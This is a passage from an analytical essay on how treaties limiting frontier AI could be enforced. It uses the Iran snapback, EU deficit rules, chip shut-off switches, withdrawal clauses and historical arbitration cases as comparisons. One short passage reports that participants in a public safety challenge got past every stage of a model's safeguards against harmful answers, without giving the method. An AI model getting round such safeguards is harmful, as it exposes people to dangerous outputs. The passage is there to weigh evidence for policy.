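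MIRI's draft requires an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, which is fast for arms control. But the Council "determines" whether a violation has occurred, again by consensus, so it could find the United States or China in breach only if the accused government agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board may treat states unequally, but it can at least rule against a member that objects. An AI treaty could require its technical staff to publish their conclusions before any government voted, which would make it harder for governments to hide a political decision behind uncertainty about the facts.

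### How the Iran snapback works

Drafters have sometimes tried to make the penalty follow without a further decision. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, in an agreement called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN's sanctions in return, and provided for a "snapback" that would restore them:

1. A participant in the deal tells the Council about an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments, in the wording that the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) quotes.
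2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so after 10 days, the Council's president must, as the FDD (2020), a Washington research group, explains.
3. The Council has 30 days from the original notice to adopt that resolution, and any permanent member can veto it.
4. If the Council adopts nothing, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally protect a friendly state by vetoing sanctions. Under the snapback, sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them suspended, so a permanent member that wants sanctions can veto their continued suspension. Any participant can start this process if it believes a breach has occurred, without having to prove the breach to anyone.

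#### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to use the snapback in August 2020. It argued, in a legal document circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding deal could not change a right the resolution had given it. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the claim, mostly because they considered that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant.

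The Council's presidents declined to put a resolution to a vote, and Secretary-General Guterres said he could not act while the matter was uncertain. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other country applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Both readings of "participant" were reasonable. The negotiators had apparently not foreseen that a government might abandon the deal and then try to enforce it, and Hart thought no drafter could eliminate unforeseen cases of this kind. The penalty was automatic only after the procedure had started, and somebody had to recognise that it had started.

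#### The European use in 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites the atomic agency's findings that Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against the deal's limit of 3.67, and held nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

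Russia, China and Iran refused to accept this, mainly because they disputed who had the right to complain. Russia argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), that the process had to start with a referral under the deal's own dispute procedure. It said the participants had never agreed that the three European governments had activated that procedure, and that those governments had broken their own promises. The Europeans answered that they had activated it in January 2020, as the deal's coordinator had confirmed at the time.

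The objectors added that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Whether the old sanctions were already back by then or had ended permanently depends on whether the snapback was valid, and no court has ruled on that.

When the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, the Secretary-General declined to treat them as restored. When European states tried in 2025, the UN Secretariat notified member states that the sanctions applied again. The Europeans had a better claim because, unlike the United States, they had never left the nuclear deal. Even so, officials had to decide both times whether the conditions for automatically restoring sanctions had been met.

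#### The sanctions a year later

The European Union restored its sanctions within two days, but the UN committee that supervises the restored UN measures has barely functioned. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the Council had to vote in March 2026 on whether to hold a meeting on the subject, and approved it 11 to 2. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported in September that the committee still had no chair, and that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to watch for violations.

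On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the Iran sanctions panel's mandate for a year. The mandate was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The British ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member, but China's ambassador said the Council had ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. Western governments may set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*.

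The snapback reimposed UN sanctions on Iran that the Security Council could not have passed by ordinary procedure, because Russia and China would have vetoed any new resolution. It also gave governments that wanted to penalise Iran a common legal basis. But it could not make Russia and China apply sanctions they considered void, and they could still block every later decision that needed a vote. Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent some of this blocking by making inspectors' mandates continue until the parties voted to end them. They would still have no way to make a large state penalise its partner.

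### The European deficit rules

European governments tried to restrain one another's borrowing by setting a numerical limit in EU law. A government's budget deficit should not exceed 3 per cent of national income, and a euro country that fails to correct an excessive deficit can eventually face a fine. Germany pressed for strict penalties in the 1990s because it feared that other countries would borrow too much. But both Germany and France exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003.

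Few people disputed the figures. The European Commission, which monitors budgets, recommended moving both countries closer to penalties, but only the Council of finance ministers could decide to do so. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed to get the required majority, and the ministers declared that they were holding both procedures "in abeyance".

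The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, the Court annulled their declaration because they could not replace the procedure in the law with one of their own, but it refused to treat the failed vote as a decision it could annul. So the law stopped the ministers from openly suspending the rules, but not from failing to apply them. Neither country paid a fine, and governments loosened the rules in 2005.

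After the debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it within ten days. The first serious test came in 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then recommended fines of zero. It considered the economic circumstances and the governments' requests, as the rules allowed, but the outcome was also politically convenient. Because the new rule made it harder for governments to block a fine, the important choice became the Commission's decision about what to recommend.

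The European case is quite strong evidence that an exact AI threshold would not produce a penalty by itself. The European rule had a clear number, reliable statistics, an independent monitor and a court whose authority both countries accepted. The fines would have been small compared with the loss of a frontier model. Using the reversed vote in an AI treaty would prevent a few powerful allies from blocking a penalty, but whoever proposed the penalty would come under the same pressure as the Commission.

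### Shut-off switches in chips

A switch built into AI chips could avoid this problem, because no ministry would have to collect a fine or stop a ship. Koopmanschap and Barten list eight detailed proposals for controlling AI hardware, and four include some kind of kill-switch. In one version, called offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital permit. When the permit expires, the chip slows down until it receives a new one, so withholding the permit penalizes the owner without anyone needing access to the chip.

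Who can sign the permits matters as much as the voting rule on a council. Suppose that the United States and China both fit such chips and share the keys:

| Arrangement | What one government can do alone | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips need regular permits signed by both | Stop the other's chips by refusing to sign | A quarrel over trade shuts down data centres |
| Chips run until both order them to stop | Keep its own chips running | The violator refuses to sign the order |
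| Chips check the limit themselves | Nothing, unless it can change the software | Nobody can correct a mistake in time |

Baker and colleagues warn that a government could use compliance locks against a rival, and mention multi-party approval as a possible safeguard. Requiring that approval would prevent one government from shutting down the other's hospitals and banks, but it would bring back the veto that kept MIRI's Council from sending inspectors to a member that objected. A third country or a court could hold a deciding key, but it would then have the discretion.

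The two governments could instead agree that any shutdown would stop chips in both countries. Each would then hesitate to use the switch in a minor dispute, because it would lose its own data centres too. But a justified shutdown would also be expensive, and the threat would be more useful to the country that depended less on AI. To use invented figures, if one country would lose 70 billion dollars a month and the other 20 billion, the second could risk bluffing more often.

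Chips that enforced a limit by themselves would come closest to removing discretion. If a chip could reliably detect that the next step would take a run past 10²⁴ FLOP and block that step, two honest officials with opposed interests would have nothing to decide about that run. But the chip would need trustworthy records of the rest of the run, which might use thousands of other chips, and someone would control the software that did the counting. Today the company that sells a chip usually approves its basic software, and the leading seller, Nvidia, is American. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier, but the parties would then have to agree on who could approve an update.

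The switches would also have to withstand attack by a government that housed the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features could, and note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of two such features. Replacing four million existing chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart describe enclosures that would destroy a chip if they detected tampering. These would make cheating harder, but a false alarm would destroy the chip before anyone could hear an appeal.

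Koopmanschap and Barten prefer a cruder last resort. If every chip were in a monitored facility, the operator could cut the power to all of them from one point. This is technically reliable, as they say, but the operator is subject to the host country's law and police, so a government that wanted the run to continue could order the power back on.

Baker and colleagues also describe a more modest permit system in which a country issues permits to its own chips while a foreign verifier watches every request. The verifier could see which chips were running but could not stop them. Governments might accept this more readily, although they would still have to decide how to respond to a run they objected to. A stricter treaty could make suspicious chips pause automatically for two days, to give inspectors time to examine the run, and then restart unless a tribunal ordered otherwise. Honest companies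 would lose some time to false alarms, and a guilty one could resume if the tribunal failed to agree.

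## Exemptions, withdrawal and the decision to lift restrictions

A government that wants to train a forbidden model can sometimes do so without breaking the treaty or tampering with a chip. It may claim an exemption, give notice and withdraw, or try to persuade the other parties that the danger has passed and the restrictions should end for everyone. The government making such a claim is often also the one that judges whether it is sound.

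### What the Council of Europe's convention leaves out

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, has written a binding convention on AI. Governments that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the article on scope leaves out, or leaves to each party, most of what matters for frontier AI:

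- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they comply with international law.
- The convention does not cover national defence at all.
- It does not cover research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- It covers companies that act for public authorities. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and may change its declaration at any time.

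A company training an unreleased model on its own account would therefore be largely outside the convention. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, complain that neither the text nor its official commentary explains what "other appropriate measures" are. In the declarations so far, Norway says it will apply the principles to companies, the European Union says it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises other appropriate measures without naming any. The convention allows no reservations except one for federal states, but governments have little need for reservations when they can choose how far the convention applies to companies.

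The exemptions reflect what each side could accept at home. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews with people involved in the negotiations. American officials refused binding rules for private companies, partly because Congress had not settled its own approach to them. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government opted out, but gave way. American officials did want the convention to cover national security, so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave their negotiators no mandate to include it in the convention.

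The convention is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States and Britain, but only one ratification, by the EU in May.

If the convention enters into force, a court could in principle reject a government's national security plea, because the text does not make the government's own opinion decisive. But the convention gives no court compulsory jurisdiction, and the parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. Members of the Council of Europe would still answer to its human rights court, which usually asks whether a security measure was necessary and proportionate. That review could help someone harmed by a surveillance system,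 but it would rarely give a foreign government grounds to stop a training run.

### The EU's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, one reason is that international law already governs defence. But the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is itself international law, also excludes defence. Military AI in Europe remains subject to the general laws of war and human rights, but neither text sets specific rules for it.

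The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption considerably. A developer that sells the same system to an army and a police force must comply with the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) predicts that some suppliers will build two versions. Most frontier models are general-purpose, so their developers could not easily claim the exemption. A government could still commission a separate model for its intelligence service.

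EU judges may narrow the exemption further. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security measure falls outside EU law only if the government carries it out without imposing duties on private companies. The AI Act exempts military and security systems whoever operates them, and Verfassungsblog argues that this conflicts with the ruling. The Court has also tried to distinguish national security, which concerns grave threats that are present or foreseeable, from public security, which concerns lasting, general risks. An official would struggle to apply that distinction to a system years before anyone uses it. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities decide how far the exemption goes.

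### Exceptions that states judge for themselves

A self-judging clause is an exception that a state may invoke based on its own assessment of its interests. The best-known example is in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that is still the basis of the World Trade Organization's rules on goods. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

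For decades it was unclear whether the words "which it considers" covered the whole clause. A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel could not review its decision, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed.

The panel disagreed and divided the clause in two. It held that it could decide whether one of the listed situations existed. It treated an emergency in international relations as an objective fact. The term meant something like armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a state, and ordinary political or economic differences were not enough. The panel could also check that the state had acted during the emergency.

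It left two other judgements to the state, which could define its essential security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them. The state still had to act in good faith. It had to describe the interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and the measure had to have some plausible connection with them. The further the situation was from war, the more the state had to explain.

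Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency after 2014, and restricting traffic near the border could plausibly protect Russian security. Winning made the panel's reasoning easier for Russia to tolerate.

In December 2022, panels applied similar reasoning to the United States. One group of cases concerned the tariffs that the Trump administration had imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018 on grounds of national security. The panels found that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panel interpreted "emergency" as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states, and found that trade and cooperation had continued.

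The Biden administration rejected the rulings. It said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions and that it would not remove the metal tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which Washington had already disabled, so the rulings could not take effect. American governments of both parties have held that only the state itself can judge its essential security.

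An AI treaty could follow Article XXI by allowing a forbidden training run only in listed circumstances. Under the 2022 reading of "emergency", a government could not justify a run by saying that its rival was catching up while the two countries still traded and talked normally. That would be a real limit, since fear of falling behind is the most likely reason for such a run. But the United States has already rejected this limit in its dispute over steel tariffs. It would probably insist that any exception in an AI treaty be wholly self-judging, and a rival that agreed would be relying on American restraint.

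The limit on a government's discretion therefore depends on both the wording of the clause and whether a court can review its use. The trade clause leaves part of the judgement to the state, but members of the trade agreement accepted compulsory panels. The Council of Europe's clause does not depend on the state's opinion, but there is no court to rule on whether a state has met its terms. If negotiators could secure only one of these protections, a court with a partly self-judging clause would be more useful than stricter wording without a court, because the government would at least have to give its reasons to a body that could reject them.

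### Leaving the treaty

Withdrawal gives a government more freedom than an exemption, because it ends the obligation altogether. Koremenos's work on flexibility suggests that states may not join at all without some such clause. A party to the Council of Europe's convention can leave at any time, on about three months' notice and without giving a reason.

Arms control treaties usually set more conditions on withdrawal. Under the standard formula, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. The words "if it decides" make the clause self-judging. The party must give notice and usually has to say what the events were.

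In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of US withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it hindered defence against future missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. The treaty allowed withdrawal in response to "extraordinary events", but no such attack had taken place, so Bush's justification rested partly on a forecast. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not try to stop it. Thirty-two members of Congress sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the president could withdraw alone.

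The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still constrained the timing, because withdrawal required six months' notice. The US withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and workers broke ground for a missile defence site in Alaska two days later. The six-month wait mattered little to a construction programme that would last for years, but a similar delay in AI could cover most of a training run, or nearly all of one country's lead over another.

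North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much more contentious. The treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed only one day of the original notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

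Many governments have never accepted North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty, and in 2006 the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement. Other states evidently thought they could review a decision that the treaty leaves to the withdrawing party. Their view helped to justify sanctions, but it did not bring inspectors back permanently, and North Korea still decided for itself whether to build nuclear weapons.

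A government may also stop complying without formally leaving. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty, which has since expired, had no clause on suspension. Russia accused the United States of breaches, and suspending let it avoid both the notice period and the embarrassment of withdrawing.

#### Notice and the surrender of chips

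MIRI's draft treaty would make leaving much harder by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI chips before it goes. These requirements are meant to prevent a party from using the treaty to catch up and then leaving with everything it needs for a forbidden training run.

If a state had to hand over its chips to withdraw, a government that wanted to race would gain nothing by leaving lawfully. It would be more likely to keep the chips and break the treaty openly. The rule would still be useful, because refusing to hand over the chips would be a clear breach that other states could see months before any new model was ready. But the rule would also apply to a government with a good reason to leave, such as proof that its rival was cheating, and that government would have to give up its chips while still facing that rival. Washington and Beijing might refuse to join on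 those terms. There is also a dispute over what other states may do, including by force, to a party that leaves with its chips.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends a withdrawal notice period of only four months. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so with a longer notice period, a party might still be waiting to withdraw when the outsider began to train. Four months is short but not unusual, since about 28 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements were shorter.

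This reasoning protects the party that leaves. The parties that stay want as much warning as possible, because in Finke's scenario the departing state keeps its chips. With 100,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed, it would pass MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP about seven hours after the notice period ended. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A treaty could extend this idea by allowing four months' notice only for a threat from outside and requiring a year for any other reason. An independent body would then have to confirm that the outsider existed.

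### Conditions for lifting the restrictions

Most proposals to limit AI assume the limits will end once it is safe to continue. Finke asks how the parties would know when that is. He calls a condition for raising a compute limit a "relaxation condition", and a condition for ending the agreement permanently a "termination condition". In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, a few weaker AI powers have not, and nobody can switch off another country's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations.

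He looked for precedents in eight cases:

- four agreements on nuclear weapons and missile defence: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons;
- the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol.

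None of these treaties sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. Some have an expiry date, and nearly all explain how a single state can leave. Nobody expects nuclear or biological weapons to become safe, so the negotiators had no reason to specify when states could resume building them. An AI treaty would need a clause that does this, for which there is almost no precedent.

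Finke rates seven kinds of condition on their accuracy, their verifiability, how much sovereignty they leave to states and how good their precedents are. An accurate condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it. A verifiable condition lets the parties tell without ambiguity when somebody has met it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
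|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

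"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of advanced AI, including cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only condition he rates high for accuracy. He thinks parties should value accuracy most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

If a treaty sets no condition for ending, the general law of treaties applies. The parties can end the treaty if they all agree, but a state can leave alone only in narrow circumstances, such as a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress in AI would probably qualify, but this is doubtful because negotiators who had read his paper would find it hard to argue that such progress was unforeseen. The International Court of Justice also reserves this plea for exceptional cases, and in 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a treaty on Danube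 dams.

#### Accuracy against verifiability

Finke's own ratings only weakly support his claim that accuracy and verifiability generally trade off. No condition scores high on both, but withdrawal over extraordinary events scores low on both, and three others combine medium accuracy with high verifiability. The trade-off appears mainly when preparedness is compared with a fixed date, which anyone can check but which has no connection with safety.

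Some of the ratings also look generous. He rates the absence of AI-related incidents high for verifiability, although he notes that people may dispute whether the AI or its user caused the harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A treaty would have to specify which incidents count, and somebody who wanted the restrictions to continue could deliberately cause one. The accuracy is also questionable, since a decade without incidents under restricted models is weak evidence about unrestricted ones.

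The trade-off is clearer in an experiment in which Anthropic paid people to try to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got past the safeguards on all ten. Finke suggests that a condition for relaxing restrictions could require a similar result from a more capable model. But when Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public, several people got past every stage of the challenge within five days.

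The first result was weak evidence. If attackers succeed at random at a constant rate, 3,000 hours of testing without a success gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 hours. Criminals who spent a million hours on a released model could still succeed up to about 1,000 times. To reduce that limit to one success, testers would need about 3 million hours without a successful attack, even assuming that criminals are no more skilled than the testers. A treaty could therefore lift its restrictions too early even if the test were verified exactly.

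Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a safety requirement, and Finke suggests that the parties could publish a list of problems to solve, like the prize problems in mathematics. Two hostile governments could check the same proof and agree that it was valid, but still disagree about whether the requirement described every serious way a model could do harm. Choosing the problems would therefore still require judgement.

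### Who would judge that alignment is solved

MIRI's researchers would make relaxing the restrictions depend partly on an "established consensus" that alignment methods work for superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also cites a public statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

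The word "consensus" leaves open who belongs to the group, what question they answer and how many must agree. Suppose a panel of 20 experts has to say whether the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low, and 16 say yes. That is enough if the treaty requires three-quarters to agree, but not if it requires nine-tenths. The governments that appoint the panel could change the result by replacing two members. The WHO's experts split over mpox even though they had case counts, whereas the AI panel would be forecasting the behaviour of systems that nobody had built.

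The treaty itself would make the forecast harder. MIRI's researchers expect the worst alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, where people might not recover from a failure. A ban on such systems is meant to prevent that failure, but would also prevent the experiments that would show whether an alignment method works on them. The experts would have to reason from smaller models and theory. A cautious expert could therefore reasonably withhold agreement forever, even if a bolder one found the same evidence sufficient.

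Finke doubts that experts would agree today on the conditions for relaxing restrictions, and expects a survey of American and Chinese specialists to produce no clear majority. He therefore recommends putting the decision off. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

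The delay is sensible, because five years of restrictions would show which kinds of safety research progress without larger models. But governments would still make the decision, and the expiry date would favour any government that wanted to race. It could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke mentions that it could be enough for a chosen group of parties to agree. This would stop a small state from blocking the conditions, but not the United States or China, since no useful group could leave either of them out.

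MIRI's draft has the opposite default. Its limits stay in place until the Executive Council agrees to raise them, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the restrictions even after nearly every scientist was satisfied. A country that was behind in AI might do so to stop its rival from getting further ahead. The choice between the two defaults depends on whether it would be worse to lift the limits too early or to keep them too long. If lifting them too early could be irreversible, as MIRI's researchers believe, the restrictions should continue when the parties disagree, even at the risk that one of them will hold out for selfish reasons.

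Raising the limit in small steps would make either mistake less harmful. Finke envisages a series of increases, and a treaty could make each one lapse after a year unless the parties renewed it. That would let them respond to bad results, but they could not take back what companies had learned in the meantime or a model that someone had already copied.

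## Disputes over the use of force that law settled, and those it did not

A government that expects a rival to leave a treaty or secretly break it may consider attacking before it is too late. Since 1945 the UN Charter has forbidden states to use force against one another, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs. A government that wants to attack usually claims one of these exceptions and judges the claim itself. Courts, councils and commissions have sometimes judged such claims instead, and the earliest cases predate the Charter.

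A dispute counts here as settled by law if a legal body ruled on it, the losing side had wanted a different result, and the losing side then acted as the ruling required. The second condition excludes deals that judges merely recorded, and the third excludes judgments that governments ignored. Meeting all three does not prove that the ruling caused the conduct, because a government may have its own reasons to comply. The evidence is stronger when the loser gave up something it held and could have kept.

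### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 Russia sent its Baltic Fleet round the world to fight in its war with Japan. The commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, had received reports of Japanese torpedo boats off Norway. On the evening of 21 October, a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble met a Swedish vessel, fired on it, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking from all sides. A few hours later the admiral's own division came upon about thirty steam trawlers from Hull, fishing on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, and opened fire, hitting trawlers and one of Russia's own cruisers. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the shooting lasted ten to twelve minutes, killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a boat.

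British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident* recounts that crowds protested in London and the British Home Fleet prepared for action. France suggested an international commission of inquiry, a procedure that the Hague Convention of 1899 had created for disputes about facts. The convention recommended such inquiries only where neither honour nor vital interests were at stake. Britain and Russia plainly thought their honour was at stake but agreed to the inquiry anyway, which supports Lauterpacht's view that such exceptions depend on what governments are willing to accept.

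Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria-Hungary, reported on 26 February 1905, four months after the shooting. Choate (1905) sent the full text to Washington in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*. A majority found that there were no torpedo boats nearby and that opening fire was "not justifiable". One telling piece of evidence was that another Russian division had passed the same fishing fleet earlier that night, lit up the nearest boats with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. The Russian commissioner dissented, saying that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire. But all five declared that the findings cast no discredit on the military qualities or humanity of the Russian fleet's admiral.

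Russia accepted the report and paid about 300,000 dollars. The case passes the test, since Russia's agents had argued that the circumstances justified the firing. It passes less impressively because Papers Past's *North Sea Commission*, a press report from two weeks before the ruling, reports that the same agents offered to compensate the victims. Russia had already conceded the money and was defending only its admiral's reputation, which the commissioners took care to protect. The inquiry probably helped most by giving two angry governments four months in which neither had to fight or apologise.

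### The League Council and the Greek-Bulgarian clash

On 19 October 1925 Bulgarian border guards killed a Greek officer and a Greek soldier. *New Histories* (2011), a university history magazine, dates the clash to 22 October and repeats the popular story that the soldier was chasing his dog across the border. *Greece Invades Bulgaria* (Cox, 2023) places the clash in the context of years of cross-border raids by Macedonian nationalists based in Bulgaria. Greece gave Bulgaria 48 hours to apologise, punish those responsible and pay two million francs. It then sent more than a thousand troops into Bulgaria with artillery and aircraft, and they advanced about eight kilometres.

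On 23 October Bulgaria appealed to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whose founding Covenant made any threat of war a concern of the whole League. Within hours, Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and president of the League Council, telegraphed both governments to stop fighting. Papers Past's *A Close Shave* reports that investigators later discovered the Greek government had ordered a general offensive for 8.30 the next morning, but the offensive did not go ahead.

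When the Council met on 26 October, Greece said that it would leave once Bulgarian troops had left Greek soil, and Bulgaria said that it had none there, according to Papers Past's *Quick Action*. Briand held that the fighting had to stop and the troops had to go home at once, while the question of who owed what to whom could wait for an investigation. The Council could therefore act without first deciding who was right. It gave the governments 24 hours to order a withdrawal and 60 hours to complete it, and sent British, French and Italian officers to check.

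The Council also had force behind it. While it waited for Greece's answer, it considered sanctions for the first time in its history, and Britain, France, Italy and Spain were reportedly ready to blockade Greece, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *All Over* (1925). Greece, which had a long coastline and no ally among the naval powers, withdrew within days. In December the Council adopted the findings of a commission under a British diplomat, Sir Horace Rumbold. Papers Past's *League of Nations* reports the conclusion that Greece had not premeditated its invasion, but that the invasion was unjustified and Greece should pay 30 million leva within two months. Cox puts the sum at £45,000, after a deduction for the original shooting, and says Greece paid in February 1926.

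This is a clearer success than the Dogger Bank inquiry. Greece abandoned an offensive it had already ordered and paid compensation, though it had wanted to receive it. The Council was a committee of governments, so the case shows a political body enforcing a legal rule whose meaning was hardly in doubt.

An episode two years earlier shows how much the outcome depended on who invaded. In August 1923 gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil, and Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. New Histories describes the League as deciding for Italy, but the decision came from the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of the wartime Allies on which Italy sat. Greece had to pay 50 million lire even though it had been invaded, and Italy then withdrew. In 1925 Greece had to pay again, this time as the invader. Italy was a great power with a permanent seat on the Council, and nobody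 was ready to blockade it.

### Libya and the Aouzou Strip

Libya and Chad disputed the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert along their border, from 1973. According to The Independent's *Chad victory* (1994), the strip covered 45,000 square miles and was thought to hold oil and uranium, and the dispute had caused two wars. In 1987 Chadian troops in pick-up trucks drove the much better armed Libyans out of part of it for a time. In Algiers in 1989, the two governments promised to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice if they could not settle it themselves, and they took it there in 1990.

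Libya and Chad disagreed about the judges' task. Libya said that no boundary had ever existed and asked for one, basing its claim on rights inherited from the local people, a religious order, the Ottoman Empire and Italy. Chad said that a boundary already existed. The International Court of Justice's *Territorial Dispute (Libyan Arab Jamahiriya/Chad)* bases its answer on a treaty of friendship that Libya signed in 1955 with France, which then ruled Chad. The treaty recognised the frontiers that followed from older agreements listed in an annex, but did not draw a line itself.

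Libya objected that some of the listed agreements had not been in force. The Court replied that the parties would not have listed them unless they had agreed to treat them as binding. The treaty could also be ended after 20 years, but the Court held that an agreed boundary outlasts the treaty that created it. On 3 February 1994 it ruled for Chad by 16 votes to 1, with only the judge Libya had appointed for the case dissenting. The text was clear enough that judges from many countries reached the same result.

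According to UN Peacekeeping, Libya's withdrawal began on 15 April, monitored by 25 officers from each country and a handful of UN observers, and both governments declared it complete on 30 May. Libya had wanted to keep the strip and had soldiers in it, but it left less than four months after losing the case.

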